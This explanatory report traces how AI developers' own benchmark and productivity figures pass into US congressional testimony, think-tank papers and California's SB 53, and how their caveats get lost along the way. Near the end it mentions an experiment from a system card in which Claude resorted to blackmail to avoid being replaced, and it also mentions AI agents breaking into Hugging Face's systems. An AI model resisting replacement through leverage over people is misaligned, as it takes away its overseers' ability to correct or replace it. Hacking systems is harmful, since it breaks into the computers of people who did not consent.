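# How AI developers' own benchmark results reach legislation and policy analysis

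## What is a developer-reported benchmark result?

A developer-reported benchmark result is a score that an AI company publishes after testing its own model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An independent result comes from a body that did not make the model, such as a government institute or an academic group. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their own scores when they announce new models. Witnesses then repeat these scores to the US Congress, and committee staff and think-tank researchers include them in reports. Legislators also draw on them in bills, though less often.

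Many developer-reported scores first appear in a system card (some companies call it a model card or model report), the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. Others appear in release papers, company blog posts and model pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When the research group Epoch AI collected companies' own scores on one science test, it took most of them from these other sources.

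### From tasks to a percentage

In a 2025 primer for policymakers and journalists, Aspen Digital compares benchmarks to standardised tests in schools. A benchmark typically has a set of questions with expected answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right. Two well-known benchmarks show how much more can go into producing a score.

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the 448 questions of the full GPQA set so that a web search would help little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a paper that uses the test, skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even though they spent more than half an hour on average with the open web. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject got 65%. The Diamond version keeps 198 of the hardest questions, which both expert checkers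 answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. The model answers with a letter, and a program checks it against the answer key.

Each GPQA Diamond question is therefore worth about half a percentage point, and blind guessing earns about 25%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark came out, scored 39%, about 14 points above guessing. The experts' 65% is their score on the full set of 448 questions, so it is not directly comparable with a model's Diamond score.

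SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real fault that someone reported and programmers later fixed in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, then edits the code. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the model has fixed the fault. The rest passed both before and after, so they check whether the model's edit has broken something else. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. A model that solves 375 of the 500 tasks scores 75%.

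The word "Verified" refers to a screening of the original SWE-bench. OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers, who examined 1,699 of its tasks, with three people reviewing each task. A task was removed if any of the three raised a serious objection. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct fix.

### What the percentage leaves out

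Suppose a company announces that its model scores 75% on SWE-bench Verified. A reader would need much more information to interpret that score or run the test again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, lists what an evaluator should record. Much of the list concerns evaluation settings, which are everything besides the model that affects a score, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring method. One setting that matters a great deal in software tests is the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps.

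| Missing from the bare score | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Several releases can share a name. OpenAI's 2024 figures for GPT-4o apply to the release of 13 May 2024. |
| Benchmark version | With the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. |
| Prompt | Instructions that suit one model may hold another back. |
| Scaffold | GPT-4 solved anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, depending on the scaffold. |
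| Number of attempts | A model that passes if any one of five tries succeeds will usually outscore the same model with one try. |
| Computing budget | More reasoning effort generally raises the score, and the cost. |
| Uncertainty | Another sample of similar questions would give a somewhat different score. |
| Who ran the test | A developer picks the settings for its own model and has an interest in the outcome. |

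The scaffold figures are the most striking in the table because they all used the same model, GPT-4. Models are also hard to compare on SWE-bench's public ranking, where simple programs that call a model in a loop compete with systems that make several attempts and review them. The maintainers therefore keep a separate view for comparing the models themselves.

Under the network's guidance, evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses a question cannot answer it correctly. They should record which provider ran the model too, since the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers. The guidance is for outside testers and does not bind developers. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued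 a draft of similar voluntary practices. NIST wrote in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### How precise is a score?

A reader can estimate the uncertainty in a score from two numbers, the score and the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers might have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, then for a score *p* on *n* questions:

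standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.0194, or about 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 71% to 79%. GPQA Diamond has fewer questions, so the same score has a standard error of about 3.1 points and an interval from 69% to 81%.

These margins are wide compared with the gaps that companies advertise. Suppose a rival model scores 78% on the same 500 software tasks. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.7 points, so a lead of three points could easily be luck. Miller recommends a more precise method, which compares the two models question by question and makes use of the tendency for models to get the same questions wrong. But an outsider who has only the two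 headline percentages cannot use it. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

The formula can also understate the uncertainty in a benchmark score because it assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was about three times the simple one. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 projects, so a standard error of 1.9 points may well be too low if a model tends to do well or badly on a whole project at once. The standard error also doesn't account for a favourable scaffold or a wrong answer key. According to Aspen Digital, researchers found wrong or unsupportable answers to about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions on Humanity's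 Last Exam, a popular test of graduate-level knowledge. Adding more questions of the same quality would shrink the standard error without reducing the share of wrong answers in the key.

### From a score to a capability claim

A score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified means that one model, under specific settings, solved 375 specific tasks. People usually want to know something broader. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show which has the higher generalized accuracy. The standard error above applies to generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy,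 because the questions in the fixed set are already known.

Even generalized accuracy covers only questions of the same kind as the benchmark's. A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do, and it often covers much more, such as doing a software engineer's job or reasoning like a scientist. The software developers who screened SWE-bench Verified judged that 196 of its 500 tasks would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. A high score is good evidence that a model can make short repairs to established Python projects when someone has already described the fault, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or maintain one for a year.

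A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define that ability before they run any tests, and to say what the definition excludes. It treats external validity, whether results under test conditions carry over to real use, as a related concern. For example, many AI systems for diagnosing skin disease score highly on a standard collection of images. Aspen Digital notes that when researchers tested popular ones on a benchmark that reports results by skin tone, the systems did significantly worse on darker skin. The original scores could be accurate and still mislead a hospital whose patients differed from the people in the images.

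### Contamination, held-out tests and replication

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, who may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw them. Contamination can be unintentional, because many developers train their models on public code, and the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and their human-written fixes are public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because of contamination and because it had found faulty tests that the earlier screening missed.

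One defence is a held-out benchmark, whose makers keep the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST began a testing programme of this type in July 2026, using data that developers do not see in advance. But outsiders cannot read the questions either, so they have to trust that the testing body wrote good ones.

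Replication means running a test again by the same method to see whether it gives the reported score. This is stricter than producing an independent result, because an outside tester may use different settings or even different tasks. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on the 484 of 500 tasks that the group could validate on its own computers, and notes a major change of scaffold in February 2026. A developer may have reported its own test correctly even if Epoch AI's score for the same model differs.

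Independent results can still show whether developers' numbers are roughly right. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models, each from a different company, and found no statistically significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. This suggests that developers did not grossly exaggerate their results on this test, but the comparison is less able to detect small advantages because Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points. Of the seven scores that came from the developers themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, by 1.4 points on average, though with so few models this could be chance.

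### The policy documents that carry the numbers

How closely anyone checks a score after it leaves the system card depends on the kind of document it enters. Written testimony is the statement a witness files with a congressional committee before a hearing, often 24 to 48 hours ahead. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that does research for legislators, describes the House of Representatives' procedure in *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Staff may summarise the statement and prepare questions from it, and the committee usually publishes it afterwards. Witnesses from outside government must disclose federal grants and contracts, but most committees rarely ask anyone to testify under oath. None of these steps requires anyone to check a figure before it enters the record. A member who doubts a figure can challenge it during questioning, when the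 rules guarantee each member five minutes per witness.

A committee report usually accompanies a bill that a committee sends to the full chamber, though committees also publish reports on their own inquiries. Most House reports on bills cover the bill's purpose and the need for it, its cost, the committee's votes and the changes the bill would make to existing law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Reports* (2022). A benchmark score would fit most naturally under the need for the bill, where the committee argues for the bill.

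The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also writes its own reports, which go through a more formal check. CRS tells legislators that its analysts use primary sources whenever they can, vet those sources and "double-check all statements of fact". A separate CRS office edits and reviews research before release. For a developer-reported result, however, the primary source is the developer. An analyst who traces a score to the system card has confirmed only that the company published it. To find out whether the company measured it well, someone would have to rerun the test or find an independent result.

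Think tanks, the research institutes that publish on policy, each set their own rules on whether outside reviewers read a paper and whether anyone traces its numbers to their source. Unless an institute publishes its review policy, readers can tell little from its name about how a paper was checked.

Some bills open with findings, a section where the legislature states the facts on which it is acting. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) calls findings "generally unnecessary". A member who wants them must supply a draft, which the office's lawyers help edit, but the guide does not make the lawyers responsible for verifying the facts. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a CRS guide, explains that findings generally have no independent legal effect and cannot override the plain meaning of a law's operative provisions. If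 the bill passes, the findings become part of the statute, and judges may consult them when a provision is ambiguous or when someone challenges the law under the Constitution. In a free-speech case, for example, a court may examine whether the findings document the harm that Congress wanted to prevent, because a restriction on protected speech cannot rest on speculation.

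## How do developers' numbers reach hearings and think-tank papers?

Developer-reported results reach policymakers in four main ways: a company sends its own witness to a hearing, an industry body it supports testifies, an independent expert repeats the company's figure, or a report or index compiles it with others, as Stanford University's annual AI Index does for the whole field. In every case the company did the measuring, but legislators hear the number from a different person, often with fewer caveats than the company gave. Individual cases show how this happens, but finding out how often would take a count across many hearings and papers.

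### An industry body testifies

On 4 June 2026, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. One witness, Chris Meserole, heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models continue a long-standing trend rather than marking a sudden jump. Much of his argument concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026.

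Meserole drew on a mixture of company and outside sources.

| Claim in the testimony | Source that Meserole gives | Who produced the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws | Anthropic's system card | Anthropic |
| Mythos scored 93% on SWE-bench Verified | None, though the text calls it "Anthropic's reported score" | Anthropic |
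| The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified | None | Not stated |
| A forecast made in early 2025 put the score at 87% by early 2026 | The forecasters' paper | Outside researchers |
| A version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range, a practice network for attacks | The tester's own report | A UK government body |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 found 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software | The researchers' paper | University researchers |
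| Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 such flaws | A Google executive's public post | Google |

Part of the case holds without any results produced by developers. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, ran the cyber range, and the Berkeley researchers used the companies' models but did their own testing. These results support the claim that AI agents can do serious security work on their own. The claim that progress is on trend depends more on Anthropic, because the latest and highest score in the comparison is Anthropic's own.

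Meserole stated the CyBench result as fact and disclosed only in a footnote that it came from the company. The sentence doesn't give the prompt, scaffold or number of attempts. For the 93%, Meserole kept the most important qualification by naming Anthropic in the text. But neither the 93% nor the 80% has a footnote, and a reader cannot tell whether the testers used similar settings for both.

Meserole's argument depends on the scores being close to the forecast. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from roughly 60% in early 2025 to 87% in early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026, which Meserole lists as Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, scored about seven points below that. Mythos then scored six points above it, which Meserole called "only slightly above" the projection. The forecast would have kept rising after early 2026, so a fair comparison for April would use a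 figure somewhat higher than 87%, which helps Meserole's case.

The same four numbers are also consistent with a slower year than expected followed by a jump. Scores rose about 20 points during 2025 and then another 13 in a few months. Percentage points also make gains near the top of a scale look small. A model that scores 80% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified leaves 100 unsolved, and a model that scores 93% leaves 35. One way to allow for this is to count the tasks a model solves for each one it misses. This ratio is 1.5 at 60%, 4 at 80% and about 13 at 93%. By this measure, the leading score grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and 3.3-fold in the few months up to Mythos. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, since the standard error of a 93% score on 500 tasks is about 1.1 points. Whether Mythos was on trend therefore depends partly on the scale used to draw the trend.

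An inflated score from Anthropic would barely weaken Meserole's argument. If the true score were 89%, Mythos would be even closer to the forecast. Contamination is a greater problem because it could affect the whole trend line. If each new generation of models had seen more of the answers, scores would have climbed smoothly even without a matching gain in skill. OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores less than four months before the hearing, partly because of contamination. Meserole introduced the benchmark to the subcommittee simply as "a challenging software engineering benchmark".

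Repairing software also differs from attacking it. Meserole addressed this with a second series, which counted flaws that AI agents had found in real software. An agent in a 2024 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found one. The Berkeley researchers found 15 in the spring of 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer. These counts come from different teams that searched different programs with different amounts of effort, so they don't measure a single ability over time. The series also stops in 2025. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. That figure also comes from a developer and reflects a much larger search, but 1, 15, 20 and 10,000 are hard to read as a steady trend.

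The trend argument mattered for policy because a legislator who believed that Mythos had broken the trend might reasonably want new channels for sharing information about AI risks. Meserole told the subcommittee that the testimony would not advocate specific measures, but then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones. The Frontier Model Forum runs one of those existing channels.

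### An independent expert repeats the figures

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) cites the subcommittee's chairman as saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Several witnesses came from outside research groups, including Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He said it was critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what people have actually observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But when witnesses discussed the speed of research inside AI companies, they had to rely largely on what the companies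 had published.

Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn, leads Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, and co-wrote the forecast that Meserole had cited in June. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), posted on the day of the hearing, gave two sets of figures to show that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than people's means of keeping them safe. On a test of making a small model's training code run faster, Claude's result rose from 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, "a roughly 17-fold improvement in less than a year". Claude was also leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

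The speedups come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about how much of AI development the company has handed over to AI. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

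Anthropic puts its main warnings in a footnote. It says the model's speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It tells readers not to treat the result as a real-world training speedup and says the absolute multiple is "not the figure to anchor on". It recommends comparing models with each other, or with the human, on the same code.

Hobbhahn's 17-fold figure compares the two models' speedups (52 divided by 3 is about 17), which is the kind of comparison Anthropic recommends. It means that Mythos's code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, not that Mythos was 17 times as good at research. In the passage, Hobbhahn mentions one important limit, that the task involved a small model, but leaves out the footnote's warnings, the human result, and the fact that Anthropic designed and ran the test. A reader who knows Apollo Research as an independent tester could easily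 suppose that Apollo measured the speedup itself.

Even a real 52-fold gain in one step of a project would speed up the whole project by much less. Anthropic's essay refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ( (1 − *f*) + *f* / *s* )

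Suppose the code takes half a project's time. Making it run 52 times as fast would make the whole project 1.96 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

Anthropic's essay itself separates some claims from their qualifications. Near the top, Anthropic states that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Further down, it makes the comparison with 2024 alone and adds that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Someone who quotes only the opening will repeat the eightfold figure without that caveat.

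The 26% comes from a different page, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. To interpret the figure, a senator would need to know what counts as leading a piece of research and whether the 26% is a share of projects, working hours, computing power or something else, since each could give a different result. Hobbhahn linked to Anthropic's page but gave neither definition in the sentence. On the page, Anthropic describes the measure both as AI-led research and as "how much of AI R&D is performed by AI itself". In ordinary English these are different things, because a scientist can lead a project in which assistants perform most of the work. Anthropic produced the published snapshot itself, but says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measures such as this one.

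A third witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, told senators that AI systems write "almost all the code" at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the text of his five-minute talk, published afterwards, gives no source for the claim. Anthropic measured the share at more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. "Almost all" is a fair summary of the leaders' estimate but a generous description of the measured share. Kokotajlo's claim also covers OpenAI, which Anthropic's figures don't measure.

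### A company witness gives the figure in different units

The training test may have reached Congress 15 months earlier, in June 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who later co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) reported that Anthropic had asked various models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of 200%, and an experienced human software engineer achieved 400%.

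This sounds like the same test. Anthropic says it runs the training test at every release, and it released Opus 4 the month before Clark testified. Strictly speaking, a 200% speedup makes something three times as fast, which matches the 3x Anthropic later gave for Opus 4. The human figure is harder to reconcile, though.

| Clark's figure | As an increase in speed | As a multiple of the original speed | Anthropic's later figure |
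|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 200% | 3x | 2x | About 3x |
| Human engineer, 400% | 5x | 4x | About 4x |

Clark's result for Opus 4 matches only if the percentages are increases, while the human result matches only if they are multiples. The 26.25% given for an older Claude model in the same passage only makes sense as an increase, because as a multiple it would mean the model had slowed the code to about a quarter of its original speed. Clark may have mixed the two conventions. Clark's figures also appear to be medians, whereas Anthropic later gave an average for Opus 4, and the two can differ a lot when results vary widely. Both documents probably describe the same test, but the numbers alone do not prove it.

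The ambiguity affects how fast progress appears. A legislator who read 200% as twice the original speed and then saw Anthropic's 52x would conclude that the result had improved 26-fold. One who read it as three times the original speed would get the same 17-fold improvement as Hobbhahn.

When a company testifies for itself, the committee knows whose number it is hearing and can ask the witness what the units mean, which an outside expert may not know. But the written statement gave members little basis for questions. It does not describe the code that the models had to speed up, how long each model had, or how Anthropic chose the human engineer, and its only footnote is about semiconductor manufacturing.

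### An outside group examines the company's data

Anthropic has also published broader estimates of how much AI helps its staff. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic considered this plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, citing METR's research showing that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

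In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the report's staff survey to be weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

Even if the fourfold estimate is right, a policymaker would still want to know how much faster AI itself is improving, and people who accept the estimate disagree widely on this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall rate of progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the one Anthropic observed, which for a fourfold gain means about 40x. The author was very sceptical, at least if the survey measures how much faster staff get through their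 work, and guessed that about 5x would be enough.

Amdahl's law shows how a modest disagreement about where research time goes can become an eightfold disagreement about how productive staff would have to be, although neither side necessarily used it. If doubling overall progress takes a 40-fold gain in labour productivity, then labour accounts for about 51% of the time in the original process, and the rest goes on things like waiting for experiments to run. If a fivefold gain is enough, labour accounts for about 63%. A fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast on the first assumption and 1.9 times as fast on the second.

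In November 2026, five weeks after the Senate hearing, METR published a more direct estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the work. The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

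"Twice the pace" is the middle of a wide range. METR's estimate ran from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included models from other companies. Progress that used to take a year would take about 11 months at 1.1x and about four months at 2.9x. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not hold for messier work.

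METR reached its estimate through its own analysis, but the data came from Anthropic, which also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see what METR concluded and how uncertain it was, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

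METR could also compare Anthropic's public account of its speedup with its private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant gain from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.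 The public wording left out Anthropic's uncertainty about the factor of two, so even an analyst who quoted it exactly would have conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had in private.

After METR published its estimate, the press shortened it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) states in its summary line that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "twice as quickly as last year". This omits the estimate's range and its restriction to well-defined tasks, and it replaces METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 with "last year". Lorica's post is also short, taking about two minutes to read, but it covers the range, the lower result with other companies' models and the redactions.

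METR's estimate also reached a UK parliamentary committee. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and repeated the baseline and the restriction to well-specified tasks. But Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which it described as commercially sensitive and potentially useful to other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

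The committee asked and got a careful restatement of the number, along with Anthropic's endorsement of it. The endorsement adds less than it might seem to, because Anthropic supplied the data. To test the estimate, the committee would need the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

### Think tanks work with what companies release

Policy analysts face the same difficulty. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, found that evidence on the automation of AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". CSET also judged that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure or forecast this automation. In its view, this makes it hard to detect a runaway acceleration in AI progress in advance, or to rule one out.

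This dependence is stronger than the usual reliance on developers' benchmark scores. When a company publishes a score on SWE-bench Verified, an outside group can run the released model on the same tasks, and a think-tank researcher can cite that result instead. Outsiders can't poll Anthropic's researchers, count the code it merges or see what share of its projects Claude leads unless the company gives them access. A think-tank researcher can describe the company's method and look for reasons to doubt it, but usually has no second measurement to compare with the company's.

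Voluntary release also affects which companies a report can cover. Anthropic has published its share of AI-written code, its staff's estimates of their productivity and its results on the training test. An author who gathers such figures will learn much more about Anthropic than about a company that publishes nothing, even if that company has automated more of its research. Repeating the figures in several papers does not solve this problem, because ten reports that cite the 52x speedup still rely on one measurement, which Anthropic made on one piece of code.

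CSET proposes collecting existing indicators more systematically, developing new ones and designing transparency measures that give outsiders better access. Systematic collection would also help with a narrower problem, the unclear units in Clark's testimony. If companies had to report the same indicator in the same form each time, readers could compare figures from 2025 and 2026 without guessing what a 200% speedup meant.

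## Do benchmark results appear in bills and laws?

Benchmark scores appear less often in bills than in testimony. A 2024 US Senate bill and a 2025 California law, both aimed at the most advanced AI models, open with findings that include no scores or test names. Developers' own results still reached the California law indirectly, through an expert report that relied on what companies had published about their models. In the European Union, benchmarks have a more direct role, because regulators can use them to decide which models face stricter rules.

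### What the findings cite

The Senate bill is S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to review advanced models before their release.

The bill's five findings rely on the warnings of authorities rather than on measurements. The sponsors attribute the risk of misuse to "the United States Government, academia, and distinguished experts", and list agencies and officials who have warned that AI could help people develop weapons. In the most specific finding, they report that a Senate subcommittee heard testimony in September 2023 that advanced models could contribute to extreme national security risks, but they don't state whether the witnesses were right.

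California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of advanced models to publish information about catastrophic risks. The law's 16 findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite an expert report and testimony to the state legislature, but no particular model or result.

Two more recent federal proposals seem to contain no findings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, goes straight from its title to 22 definitions. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a much broader discussion draft that also covers jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its official outline, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, lists no findings.

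| Measure | Findings | What the findings cite | Score or named test |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 (2024) | 5 | Federal agencies, academia, experts and a 2023 hearing | None |
| SB 53 (2025) | 16 | The California Report on Frontier AI Policy and legislative testimony | None |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | None in the summary | Not applicable | Not applicable |

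Two sets of findings are too few to show how legislatures usually justify AI bills. But scores go out of date quickly, which gives drafters a practical reason to leave them out. If Congress had written the best SWE-bench Verified score of early 2025 into a finding, the figure would have been about 20 points too low within a year.

### How developers' results reached California's law

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on advanced models, partly because it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group and prepare a report.

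An analysis of that kind needs evidence about what the newest models can do, and much of that evidence came from the companies that built them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that "Frontier AI companies' own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". They supported this with documents from three developers:

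- OpenAI reported a medium level of risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy in February 2025.
- Anthropic wrote in the same month that its next model might well need stronger safeguards. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

These are companies' judgements about risk rather than benchmark scores. A developer runs several tests, compares the results with a threshold that it chose itself, and announces whether the model crosses it. A rating of "medium" is harder to check than a score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified, because the rating combines several tests with an opinion about what they mean.

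The California Report states that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The working group cites a separate source for this figure rather than one of the OpenAI system cards it cites nearby. The figure ranks the model against people and doesn't show how many questions it answered correctly. A model could outperform nearly every expert on a hard enough test and still get most of the answers wrong.

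The working group described current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc", warned that exams written for humans may be a poor guide to how models perform in real use, and recommended ways for outsiders to verify developers' safety claims.

Legislators' staff then drew on the report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, presents the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. Staff also used evidence from developers' own publications. Citing OpenAI's launch announcement, they wrote that o3 had performed strongly on tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, "exceeding human experts in certain cases". They also described an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 in which the model resorted to blackmail to prevent its own replacement.

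SB 53 probably gained its findings late. The committee's July list of the bill's contents includes no findings, while its September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists them first. Several findings repeat the California Report's principles almost word for word, which is stronger evidence of a link between the report and the law than a citation alone would be.

Two of the legislature's changes to the wording removed references to checking what companies claim. The working group named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The legislature left third-party evaluations out of the matching finding in SB 53 and cut the phrase "as part of a trust-but-verify approach" from another. The bill's requirements for outside checks also became weaker. In July the committee proposed annual outside audits of large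 developers from 2030, but the enacted law instead requires these companies to describe how they use outside evaluators.

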